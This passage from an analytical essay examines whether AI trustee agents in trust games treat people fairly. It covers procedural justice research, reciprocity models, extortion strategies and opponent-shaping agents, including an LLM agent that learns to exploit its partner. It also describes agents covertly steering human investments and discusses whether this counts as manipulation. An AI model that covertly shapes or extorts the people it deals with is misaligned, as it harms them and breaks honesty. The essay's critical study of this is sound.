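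Thibaut and Walker thought people want process control mainly because it helps them get a fair result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They had 179 undergraduates work on a task for which an experimenter set a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Within each condition, students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, which makes nine groups of about 20.

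Students who spoke before the decision judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, when their opinion could no longer change anything, still judged it fairer than those who had no say. Receiving relevant information also raised the fairness ratings. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of having a say. So people want to be heard partly for its own sake, and an agent that asks for no opinions and gives no reasons withholds something they value separately from the money.

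But the same result is a problem for the procedural view. If people feel better treated after giving an opinion that can't matter, an organisation can stage a consultation to make them accept a bad decision. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel call it "pseudo voice" when managers invite opinions they don't intend to consider. In their survey, employees who thought their managers ignored such opinions spoke up less, and this went along with more conflict in their teams. Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that having a say can even make people angrier about a bad result once they learn that others also think it unfair. Staging a consultation is therefore risky, but mainly when people see through it.

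A token chance can work much like a token say. In *Everyone Wants a Chance*, Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2012) used the ultimatum game, in which proposers on average get more than 60% of the money. They assigned the roles by lottery and gave the less favoured player a 50%, 20%, 1% or zero chance of becoming the proposer. The more unequal the chances, the less often responders accepted a given offer. Yet responders who had a 1% chance, which was worth almost nothing in money, accepted significantly more often than those with no chance, and proposers offered them less.

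Findings like these count against using people's feelings as the test of a fair procedure. A designer could add a text box to the trust game for investors to comment after each round, but never connect it to the trustee's network. The box would probably make the agent seem fairer without changing any repayments. Someone who cares about procedure can answer that having a say matters only when it could change the decision, and that Leventhal's rules should apply to what the procedure does rather than how it looks. That seems right, but it makes the procedural view harder to apply, because asking participants whether the procedure felt fair is no longer enough.

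The two views may disagree partly because they address different questions. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) note in *An integrative framework* that the fairness of a result has more effect on how satisfied people are with it, while the fairness of the procedure has more effect on what they think of the system or institution that made the decision. An investor could be content with 240 units and still think badly of the trustee. Since the question here is whether the agent is fair, rather than whether the payment is, this research gives some support to looking at the procedure.

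### The six rules applied to the FAIR agent

The agent is more consistent across players than over time. Its network doesn't change between players, so two investors whose games had gone exactly alike should get the same treatment. But Dezfouli and colleagues found that it repaid the same investment differently in different rounds. The agent is still following a rule, as is a teacher who helps beginners more than advanced students, though the rule is more complicated than treating every case equally. Students can ask the teacher about the rule, however, while an investor who sends 10 units in both round two and round eight gets two different repayments and no explanation.

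The agent meets the rule on bias suppression more clearly than most human trustees would. As trustee, it decides in its own case, which would disqualify a human judge. But it has no use for the money, and its reward penalises a lead of 10 units equally whichever player has it.

The agent's accuracy is hard to judge. It gets no running total of what each player has earned. Apart from the latest investment and the round number, it relies on the memory of the game held in its model of the human player, and on that model's forecast of what the investor will do. Dezfouli and colleagues picked the agent's training settings by its average score over 15,000 simulated games, and then reported average results with people. The agent could do well on average and still badly misread some individuals, such as someone who sends little because they need the money rather than because they are cautious. The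 researchers don't report how often the forecasts were right for the people who played the FAIR agent.

The process fails on correctability because an investor who thinks a repayment was too low can't challenge it. They can only send less in the next round, which also reduces their own possible gains, and after the tenth round they can't do even that. The agent does make up for early imbalances later, but on its own initiative and by its own measure.

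The agent also breaks the rule on representativeness. Each investment affects its repayments by updating the forecast. But the agent uses investments to predict what the person will do next, and has no way of finding out what they would consider fair. The designers had already chosen equal totals over equal gains, a decision worth about 100 units to each investor, and do not report asking the investors about it.

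Whether the procedure was ethical depends on facts that Dezfouli and colleagues don't report. If the instructions suggested that the trustee was another person, or that it repaid at random, the procedure involved deception. If they described it accurately as a program and left out only its strategy, the charge of deception is much weaker, because people who play games for money don't usually announce their strategies. A large early repayment might still mislead someone without any false statement, and philosophers disagree about whether that kind of influence is manipulation.

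By Leventhal's rules, the FAIR agent's record is mixed and the trust game itself does fairly poorly. A human trustee would also fail on correctability and representativeness, because the game has no appeals and no messages. A human would usually do worse than the agent on bias suppression, having a reason to keep the money. Only the shifting repayments, and possibly the ethics, count against the agent in particular, and many human trustees also repay differently as the last round approaches. Leventhal was mainly interested in how institutions allocate things among people, and he expected the weight of each rule to vary with the situation.

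### When a generous repayment counts as kind

Leventhal's rules don't cover motives, but motives matter a great deal to how people judge a generous act. Economists have built models in which the kindness of an act depends on what the person expected it to lead to, and on what else they could have done. Matthew Rabin published the first of these in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), for games in which two players choose at the same time. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the idea to games with successive moves in *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (2004). With two players, their measure of the trustee's kindness is

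kindness = what the trustee expects the investor to get − the midpoint of what the investor could have got

The midpoint lies halfway between the most and the least that the trustee could have given the investor, given how the trustee expects the investor to behave. (The calculation of the least leaves out choices that simply waste money.) Options not taken matter because they determine the midpoint. If the trustee had only one possible repayment, making it would be neither kind nor unkind. Each player then values a result as

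U = own money + Y × (own kindness to the other) × (the other's kindness, as one believes it to be)

where Y is how much the person cares about reciprocity. The product is positive when both players are kind or both are unkind, so people want to return whatever treatment they think they are getting. The last term depends on a belief about another person's beliefs, since I can't tell how kind you meant to be without an idea of what you expected to happen.

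Suppose a cautious investor sends 4 units, which become 12, and the trustee returns 9. If nothing the trustee does can affect later investments, we can judge this repayment on its own. The trustee could have returned anything from 0 to 12, so the kindness of the repayment is 9 minus the midpoint of 6, or +3.

Now suppose the game has one more round and the trustee expects its repayment to affect how much the investor sends next. If it returns at least 75%, the investor will send 16 units, which become 48. If it returns less, the investor will send 4 again. The table shows both players' earnings over the two rounds under three plans that all start with a repayment of 9.

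| The trustee's plan | Investor earns | Trustee earns | Midpoint | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift: expects another 4 units whatever it does, and will return half | 47 | 9 | 44 | +3 |
| Equalise: expects 16 units, and will return 12 of the 48 | 41 | 39 | 54.5 | −13.5 |
| Maximise: expects 16 units, and will return nothing | 29 | 51 | 54.5 | −25.5 |

The FAIR reward favours the second plan because it gives the smallest gap possible in this short game, and the MAX reward favours the third because it earns the trustee the most.

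The equalising plan counts as unkind even though it leaves the investor slightly ahead, because a trustee who can attract 16 units could also return all the money those units produce, and that possibility raises the midpoint. The measure sets a demanding standard here, and a negative score doesn't make the plan unfair. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's *A Theory of Reciprocity* (2006) instead starts from the difference between the two players' payoffs and gives it less weight if the other player had no real alternative. On this approach, the gift is very kind because it leaves the investor 38 units ahead, and the maximising plan is unkind because it leaves the investor 22 behind. The equalising plan is close to neutral, with a lead of 2.

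The FAIR agent looks worse under one of these models than under the other, but its early repayment isn't much of a gift under either. If investors send more because they take the repayment for a gift and want to be kind in return, the agent gets its larger investment partly through their mistake. A simpler possible explanation is that getting 75% back is a good rate of return, and a purely selfish investor might send more in the hope of getting it again. Dezfouli and colleagues found that higher repayments generally led to higher investments, which fits both explanations.

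The models also assume a trustee with expectations and intentions. The agent has a rough equivalent of these, since its network estimates how much reward will follow each possible repayment. Whether people attribute intentions to a machine is a separate question. Researchers study it by comparing human partners with computers and random devices.

Sugden and Wang (2020) make a more basic criticism in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*. Suppose two people compete for a single prize and each does their best to win. In the models of Rabin and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, both are as unkind as they can be, however fair the rules are, because each picks the strategy that is worst for the other. Yet people don't resent an opponent for trying to win a fair game of chess. Falk and Fischbacher's model avoids this result when the rules are fair, but it still treats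 a player with an unfair advantage as unkind merely for trying to win. Sugden and Wang conclude that kind intentions and fair procedures differ.

If they are right, showing that the early repayment wasn't a gift doesn't show that it was unfair. Someone who judges by procedure needs to point to the terms on which the two players met. The investor's partner had a forecast of the investor's behaviour, while the investor had no forecast of the partner's and couldn't swap places with it.

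### Fair procedures with unequal results

If fairness depends on how a split was reached, people should accept very unequal results from a fair procedure. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) found in *Fair Procedures* that they largely do. Their main experiment was a variant of the ultimatum game in which the proposer chose among three options. Two were unequal divisions, one favouring each player. The third was an equal split in one version and an unbiased lottery between the two unequal divisions in another.

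Responders were more willing to accept an unfavourable division when the lottery had selected it than when the proposer had. They also treated a proposer who passed up the fair lottery much like one who passed up the equal split. In a second experiment, a computer drew the offers at random, and responders rejected an unequal offer more often if the draw strongly favoured the proposer than if it was unbiased. No person had chosen the offer in either case, so anger at a greedy proposer can't explain the difference. *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries* (2006), a working paper on the same experiments, adds that no existing model of fairness and reciprocity could account for the results.

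This is a problem for the view that only the split matters, since the responders reacted differently to identical splits. But it also raises an objection to the procedural view. A trustee could hold the whole joint total of 470 units until the end of the game and then toss a coin for it. The procedure would be unbiased, but half of the investors would get nothing. If that is fair, fairness seems to protect people much less than they want it to.

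Grimalda and colleagues list several later experiments in which people accepted equal chances in place of equal results only up to a point. They also describe a study by Michał Krawczyk in which groups of four people with different chances of winning a prize each proposed a tax to share out the winnings. If they had cared mainly about fair chances, they should have proposed higher taxes when the chances were more unequal, but they didn't. The evidence fits the view that people care about both fair chances and fair results. On that view, a trustee that gambled away half of its partners' earnings would fail them even if the coin was fair.

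Timing also affects whether people accept inequality. In one condition of the role-lottery experiment, Grimalda and colleagues drew the favoured player afresh before each of the 20 rounds. People then accepted even extreme inequality of chances within a round, because it evened out over the whole game. This slightly strengthens the case that the FAIR agent is fair, since the agent also let the players' earnings diverge in single rounds and brought them together later. But people in the lottery experiment knew they could be favoured in a later round, and the agent's partners had no such assurance. The later version of the study, *Procedural fairness in lotteries assigning initial roles in a dynamic setting* (2015), also reports the unexpected finding that fully equal chances didn't produce the most efficient results.

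Lotteries are a poor model of the trust game in one respect, because the result of a trust game depends on what both players choose. Sugden and Wang tested the effect of fair rules in a game of that kind, where two players competed for the highest card and could exchange the cards they held. The fair rules gave both players the same number of chances to exchange, while the unfair rules gave one player more. The winner got nine lottery tickets and the loser three. Each player could then take tickets from the other in threes, but two of every three taken were destroyed. Players took more after the unfair rules than after the fair ones, although the inequality in tickets was the same. Surprisingly, this was also true of the players whom the unfair rules had favoured.

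Chlaß (2026), in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, disputes this result. Extra exchanges improve a player's chance of winning, so the players may have disliked their lower expected earnings rather than their unequal opportunities. Chlaß also points out that the taking stage is itself unequal, because the loser moves first and usually has more options. But that stage was the same after both sets of rules, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The point about earnings is a more serious objection to Sugden and Wang's claim that people care about opportunities for their own sake. It doesn't support the view that only the final split counts, though, because people still responded to something else.

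Chlaß also reports that, in work with Gerhard Riener, players with more choices than their opponents gave up money to compensate them, but there was no evidence that players did the same when they had more information. This bears on the machine's forecast because it might suggest that people don't see an information advantage as unfair, though the finding covers only players who had the advantage, and the investors in the running case didn't.

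The hardest case for the procedural view is a MAX agent that plays openly. Suppose it tells investors at the start that it will repay well for a few rounds and keep everything in the last one, and then does so. An investor who plays on and finishes with 145 units knew the plan, so some people would call the loss fair, like a bad bet. *Mutual agreement and procedural fairness*, a recent registered trial by researchers at Heidelberg and Nottingham, tested the related idea that even a biased lottery or a lopsided game may count as fair if everyone has agreed to it. But an investor who knew the plan would probably stop sending money well before the last round, and the MAX agent would no longer earn its 270. The FAIR agent has less to lose from openness, because an investor who knew it would equalise the totals would still have a reason to invest.

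## The view that shaping is fair under certain conditions

Anyone who objects to the FAIR agent simply because it shaped its partner's investments has to explain how it differs from other good partners. A café owner who gives a new customer a free coffee hopes they will come back. Human trustees often repay well to encourage further investment, and an investor who sends more after a good repayment encourages another one. Shaping of this kind is part of reciprocity, and a rule against all shaping would forbid people from rewarding trust to get more of it.

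The middle answer is therefore that shaping is acceptable in general, but only some kinds are fair. Game theorists have worked out how far one player can control what another earns, and the fair and unfair methods of control are surprisingly similar.

### From tit-for-tat to extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet once both defect and get 1 each.

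If the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did. A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* recounts that this strategy won a computer tournament run by Robert Axelrod. But in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

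Tit-for-tat shapes the partner, who learns that it will return whatever they do, whether they cooperate or defect. Few people would call it manipulative, though, because a partner can work out the rule within a few rounds, the rule still works once they know it, and someone who follows it never finishes ahead of the partner.

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that tit-for-tat belongs to a family called zero-determinant strategies. A player using one of these strategies can enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. The name comes from their proof, which sets the determinant of a matrix to zero.

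Call the players X and Y. X looks only at the last round, and cooperates with probability p₁ if both cooperated, p₂ if only X did, p₃ if only Y did and p₄ if neither did. In a long game, the share of rounds in which X cooperates settles down, so it is the same whether we count from this round or the next. This means that X's chance of cooperating next, minus 1 whenever X has just cooperated, must average zero. For the four outcomes, these differences are p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃ and p₄. Now suppose X picks the probabilities so that, in every outcome, the difference equals α times X's payoff plus β times Y's payoff plus a constant γ. Then the average payoffs per round, s_X and s_Y, must satisfy

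α·s_X + β·s_Y + γ = 0

Y's strategy doesn't appear in this equation. Y can influence where on the line the two players end up, but can't get off it.

For example, let X cooperate with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The differences are −1/4, −3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Y's payoffs in the same outcomes are 3, 5, 0 and 1, and each difference equals 1/2 minus a quarter of Y's payoff. So 1/2 − s_Y/4 = 0, and Y averages 2 per round whatever Y does. The table compares this strategy with two others, and its last two columns give the average payoffs of X and Y.

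| X's strategy | X's chances of cooperating (p₁ to p₄) | Relation enforced | If Y always cooperates | If Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0 | s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1) | 3.73 and 1.91 | 1 and 1 |
| Even-handed (tit-for-tat) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | s_X = s_Y | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Fixing Y's payoff | 3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | s_Y = 2 | 3.67 and 2 | 0.75 and 2 |

Under the extortionate strategy, X's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times Y's. Y still does best by always cooperating, although X then cooperates in only seven rounds out of eleven. Press and Dyson call the multiplier, here 3, the extortion factor. Setting it to 1 gives a fair relation, and tit-for-tat is one way to enforce it. Tit-for-tat guarantees that the players do equally well, but they could get 1 each or 3 each. The FAIR reward doesn't distinguish between those outcomes either.

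Theorists call a strategy that fixes the partner's payoff an "equalizer", a confusing name, since it doesn't make the two payoffs equal. X can hold Y's payoff at any level from 1 to 3, and can slowly change that level to reward whatever behaviour X likes. Press and Dyson suggest that X could base the level on an arbitrary feature of Y's last 1,000 moves. This control is much more worrying than tit-for-tat because Y's earnings depend on what X wants to encourage.

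Extortion and tit-for-tat both make cooperation Y's best reply, and both tie the payoffs together. So extortion is unfair because of the ratio X demands, not because X has the power to shape its partner. How much harm the demand does depends on whether Y can refuse.

### Refusing an unfair partner

Y can refuse only by cooperating less, which costs both players money. Press and Dyson compare this to rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game. Refusing can benefit Y if X notices and lowers the extortion factor. If X has set the strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, Y gains nothing by refusing.

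Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this with 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing how long the game would last or whether the partner was a person. Some programs were extortionate. The others were generous, meaning they ensured that the program never earned more than the student. Against every program, a student could earn the most by always cooperating.

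The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing generous ones. When a student cooperated 10% less with the strongly extortionate program, the student lost about 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues see this withholding of cooperation as costly punishment. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

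In Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, this kind of resistance becomes a mathematical theory. They call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner who faces it earns most by offering a fair split. One example is a generous strategy that keeps Y's shortfall from 3 at three times X's. If X demands an extortion factor of χ, both relations have to hold at once, and solving them gives

s_X = (7χ − 1)/(3χ − 1)

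X earns 3 with a factor of 1, 2.6 with a factor of 2 and 2.5 with a factor of 3, so greed lowers X's earnings. Resisting also lowers Y's earnings. With a factor of 3, Y earns 1.5 by resisting and would have earned 1.91 by giving in. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) found that, in a simulation where players interact with their neighbours, unbending players also helped cooperation survive among others.

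In practice, resistance does not always stop extortion. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining* describes an experiment in which people could earn a bonus for being more competitive, and the extortioners did not give in even when their partners paid to resist. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports that people tried to extort in several games but succeeded only where extortion was part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. In the other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

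Unequal power makes refusal harder. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports a treatment in which one member of a group could replace another. Powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. The weaker partners of those who extorted earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

Knowing that the partner is a machine can also weaken resistance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the German experiment with 256 students in China. They varied whether the students knew they were playing a computer, and whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds. When the students didn't know, generosity earned more than extortion in games of both lengths. When they knew, the two strategies earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds extortion earned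 2.94 per round against 2.26 for generosity, and the students cooperated about equally with both. The relation that extortion enforces between the two players' payoffs implies that the students who faced it earned only about 1.65 per round.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and that the longer game gave them time to learn which choices earned more. Another reason follows from Press and Dyson's theory. Punishing a program that can't change its strategy achieves little, so a fixed program has a bargaining advantage over anyone who understands that it is fixed. For the middle answer, this means that telling people their partner is a machine isn't enough to protect them. These students didn't know what rule the machine followed, and in the long game, knowing that they were playing a machine made them easier to exploit.

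### Agents that learn to shape other learners

A zero-determinant strategy is a fixed rule that someone has to design. Machine learning researchers wanted agents that would learn on their own how to shape their partners, partly because ordinary learning agents cooperate badly. Two agents that each treat the other as a fixed part of the world reliably learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

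In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers inside two agents' networks, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's expected reward. An ordinary agent adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. Foerster and colleagues' agent instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects from the partner's next learning step. What the partner learns depends on how the first agent plays, so the first agent can choose its play partly for what it will teach. When two agents both used this method, they learned tit-for-tat.

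The method required knowing how the partner learned, and it looked only one learning step ahead. Later researchers let the shaping agent play many games in a row while the partner learned between them, and rewarded it for the whole series. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models, using a version of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters. The partner updated its network after each 20-round game, while the shaping agent updated only after five games. The shaping agent also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

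In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners got 1 each. A shaping agent got 3.96 per round and left its partner with 0.10, less than the partner would have got from mutual defection. The agent first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the partner cooperating, then slowly cut it further. In a stag hunt, where both players do best if both choose the riskier option, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each because most pairs settled for the safe option. With a shaping agent, both players got 3.96.

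Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaping agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. The agent then led its partner to cooperate, and the partner earned 2.86 per round instead of 0.10. As with the FAIR and MAX agents, the same training method produced an agent that either helped its partner or badly harmed it, depending on the reward. The model was small even by 2025 standards, and the agents could only pick moves, so we can learn little from these results about what current models could do by talking to a partner.

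Shaping can also help larger groups. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, simulated companies and investors facing climate risk. Their method makes an agent more likely to help others if its earlier dealings with them went well and less likely if they went badly, a graded version of tit-for-tat. Agents trained this way ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners. However, the simulation posed a real dilemma only after the researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original version.

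### Fairness by refusal or by forecast

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison between openly enforcing a standard and predicting each partner. It models 100 simulated human proposers and 100 simulated human receivers playing the ultimatum game. Proposers offer either half of the money or a tenth. Some receivers accept either offer, while others refuse a tenth. The simulated humans tend to copy whoever in their own role is earning more, but the AI agents among them never change strategy.

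Song and colleagues first tried AI proposers that always offer half. At best, these made the human proposers fair, but they gave receivers no reason to insist on half, because a receiver who accepts anything never earns less than one who refuses low offers. AI receivers that refuse anything below half worked much better, because proposers earn nothing from a refused offer. One such receiver was enough to make both populations fair when people copied successful players only loosely, but it took about 58 when they copied them almost perfectly.

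The researchers then designed an AI proposer that predicts what each receiver will accept. It offers half to receivers who would reject anything less, and a tenth to everyone else. About eight of these proposers were enough when people copied successful players almost perfectly, because receivers now gained by demanding half.

If only the final state of the population matters, the predicting proposer is the better design in that setting. But it reaches that state by giving a tenth to anyone who would accept it. The strict receiver applies one standard to everybody and needs no predictions. The predicting proposer was also less reliable when Song and colleagues varied the offers and the strength of copying. Populations became almost entirely fair in about 50% of cases with it, against about 88% with the simpler agents. The model also assumes that the proposer's predictions are always right.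 Because the people in it are simulated, it can't show how real receivers would feel about getting a tenth for the sake of a fairer society.

### When does steering become manipulation?

The FAIR agent's early repayments depended on a forecast of each investor, so they resemble the predicting proposer's offers in that respect. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. Robert Noggle compares the main proposals in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

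*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as, at its core, "hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines manipulation by AI as covert steering towards an objective that the system hides from the user. The FAIR agent's partners could see every repayment, but they probably didn't know that a program was choosing it using a forecast of their next move, and they had little chance to find out in ten rounds. If manipulation is hidden influence, the agent probably manipulated them, even if most of them would have welcomed its aim.

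This test doesn't fit nagging and guilt trips well, since people usually notice them and still call them manipulative. It also makes the FAIR agent look more unusual than it was. Investors in a repeated trust game can guess that a trustee who repays well hopes for more money, but they are much less likely to guess that the trustee has a model built from the choices of 232 other people.

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. If this means influence that skips deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, the FAIR agent doesn't manipulate the investor, because a good repayment is real money and gives the investor some reason to send more. If it means any influence that isn't rational, the definition is too broad, because it would count dressing well for a job interview as manipulation.

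Michael Klenk's version is harder on the agent. He thinks manipulators are negligent, in that they don't care whether their method shows the other person good reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. The FAIR reward has no term for what the investor understands, so training would have favoured a misleading repayment over an informative one whenever it brought the split closer to equal. The agent is therefore negligent in Klenk's sense by design, even when its repayments happen to be informative.

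A third group of accounts defines manipulation by the weakness it exploits or the mistake it causes. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add to their definition that the manipulator targets and exploits vulnerabilities in how people decide. Noggle's own theory, from 2025, is that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, such as forming a false belief or giving in to pressure against their better judgement.

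The FAIR agent's early repayments could easily mislead an investor. An investor who sends 4 units and gets 9 back might expect the same rate on 20 units, which would return 45. An equal split would return only 30, which is 15 less than expected but still 10 more than the investor would have had by keeping the money. With the MAX agent, an investor who made the same mistake could lose all 20 units.

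We don't know how many investors made this mistake, because the researchers didn't ask about beliefs. Some may simply have concluded, correctly, that the trustee repaid well enough to be worth trusting. A test from Alan Strudler, whom Noggle quotes, could separate these cases. Strudler says influence is manipulative if it works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. The MAX agent's steering clearly depends on ignorance, since nobody who foresaw its last repayments would keep sending money. The FAIR agent's steering might not, because an investor who expects equal totals has good reason to invest. Strudler's test seems the most useful one for a designer, who can explain the method to people and see whether they still respond.

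Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, approach the question from the machine's side. They identify four things to look for, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and say that none is easy to measure. Covertness is close to the test of hidden influence, but the other three add something:

- Incentives: a system has an incentive to influence someone if changing the person's behaviour is one route to a higher reward. The FAIR agent had one whenever an investor might send too little for the totals to become equal.
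- Intent: Carroll and colleagues use this word without implying a mind. A system has intent if something like planning about the effects of its behaviour explains what it does. The FAIR agent estimates the future reward from each repayment, so it plausibly qualifies. A researcher could check by training the same agent with simulated investors who ignore repayments. If its large early repayments disappeared, they had been there for their influence.
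- Harm: one definition they discuss says that an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. The agent's partners did better than they would have by never investing, but worse than people who met the random trustee. The answer depends on which alternative we compare with.

The agent clearly had an incentive to influence people and probably had intent in this minimal sense, but so does a human trustee who repays well to attract a larger investment. Covertness and harm better distinguish acceptable from unacceptable steering, and the FAIR agent is more open to objection for its covertness than for harm.

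Even if the agent did manipulate people, it may not have wronged them. Most philosophers think manipulation is sometimes justified, and some think it isn't wrong at all in certain settings, such as bluffing in a game. A trust game for a few dollars might be another such setting. But poker players know that others will bluff, while people who signed up for an investment task may not have expected anything similar. Benefiting someone doesn't settle the matter either, since people still argue about whether it is manipulative to "nudge" patients or shoppers towards choices that are good for them, even when they agree on the benefit.

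### A trustee that announces its rule

A designer can avoid much of this argument by having the trustee explain its rule to the investor before the first round, for example: "You will get back twice what you send, minus 10. If you send less than 5, you will get nothing back." This rule makes the two players' earnings as equal as possible in every round, assuming the trustee can return any amount.

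An investor who sends I units earns 20 − I if I is at most 5, and 10 + I if it is more. Sending nothing earns them 20 and sending everything earns them 30, so a purely selfish investor who believes the announcement should send all 20 units every time. Over ten rounds, each player would finish with 300, compared with about 235 in the experiment. The trustee still shapes what the investor does, but it does so by giving them a reason they can check, without training data, a forecast or a neural network.

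Under this rule, however, the investor's earnings fall before they rise, and the investor only breaks even at 10 units. A cautious person who isn't told the rule will probably start with a small amount, get little or nothing back, and conclude that the trustee is cheating. Instead of explaining the rule, the FAIR agent solves this problem with large early repayments, which steer a cautious investor past the point where equal splitting loses money.

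An announced rule can also remove the dip. The table compares the original rule with two others and lists the investor's earnings before the trustee's.

| Announced rule | Investor sends 0 | Sends 5 | Sends 10 | Sends 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals in every round | 20, 0 | 15, 15 | 20, 20 | 30, 30 |
| Equal totals, but the investor never loses by sending | 20, 0 | 20, 10 | 20, 20 | 30, 30 |
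| Equal gains (two thirds back) | 20, 0 | 25, 5 | 30, 10 | 40, 20 |

Under the second rule, the trustee returns what the investor sent if that is less than 10, and otherwise splits equally. This gives up equality for small investments so that people can try the rule out safely, and both players still end up with 30 if the investor sends everything. The third rule rewards every unit sent but is designed for a different split.

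The investor has to believe the announcement, and a dishonest trustee could make the same one. Under the original rule, the investor can test the trustee by sending 10, and loses nothing if the trustee is honest, because an honest trustee returns all 10. But the investor cannot test whether the trustee will keep its word in the last round. An agent that announces a fair rule and then breaks it treats its partner worse than one that never explained itself, so openness is worth little unless someone else can enforce the rule.

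### The conditions

The extortion experiments, the accounts of manipulation and the open rule together suggest four conditions for fair shaping:

- Openness: the partner knows, or could easily find out, that the agent is responding to their choices, by what rule and for what purpose. The FAIR agent probably failed this.
- Ability to refuse: the partner can hold back without losing much. The FAIR agent's investors could always keep their 20 units. Someone whose job or medical care depended on the agent would be in a much weaker position.
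- No exploited error: the shaping would still work if the partner understood it. For the FAIR agent this is plausible but untested.
- Benefit to the partner: the partner ends up better off than if they had refused to deal with the agent. The FAIR agent met this on average, but its reward didn't guarantee it, because an equal split can leave someone who invests little with less than they would have had by sending nothing.

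One objection is that decent people often break the first condition. The café owner doesn't put up a sign explaining what the free coffee is for. But customers don't need one, because they already know how such offers work. People have no such experience of a trustee that uses a model of human investors to choose its repayments, so its designers have more to explain.

A more serious problem is that an honest extortioner can meet all four conditions. Suppose X announces an extortion factor of 3 and sticks to it. Y knows the rule, can refuse by defecting, makes no mistake by cooperating, and earns 1.91 instead of 1, while X earns 3.73. The conditions assess whether X shaped Y's choices in an acceptable way, but they allow almost any division of what the two produce. Someone who holds the middle view therefore also needs a standard for the split, and has to defend it against alternatives such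 as equal gains.

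## Do people judge a machine partner by the split or by its intentions?

The three answers imply different reactions from a human partner. If only the split matters, someone who gets 2 units while their partner gets 8 should mind just as much when a pair of dice decided the split as when a person did. If motives matter, the reaction should depend on whether anybody intended the split. Economists have tested this by keeping the money the same and changing who or what decides.

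People's reactions indicate what a partner is likely to resent, which an agent needs to know if it depends on that partner's contributions. But these reactions can't settle what fairness is, because people can feel better treated when they are given a say or a chance, even if it is worth nothing.

### Offers from a person, a third party or a computer

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Blount applied this method to the ultimatum game. The offer came from a computer that picked it at random, from a neutral third party, or from a proposer who would keep the rest. If responders refuse low offers only to punish greed, they should accept any offer from the computer or the third party.

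Only half of this prediction held up. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, a review by Fehr and Schmidt (2006), reports that responders accepted substantially less when the computer made the offer, but not when the third party did. So they seem to have minded someone deciding to give them little, even when that person gained nothing by it.

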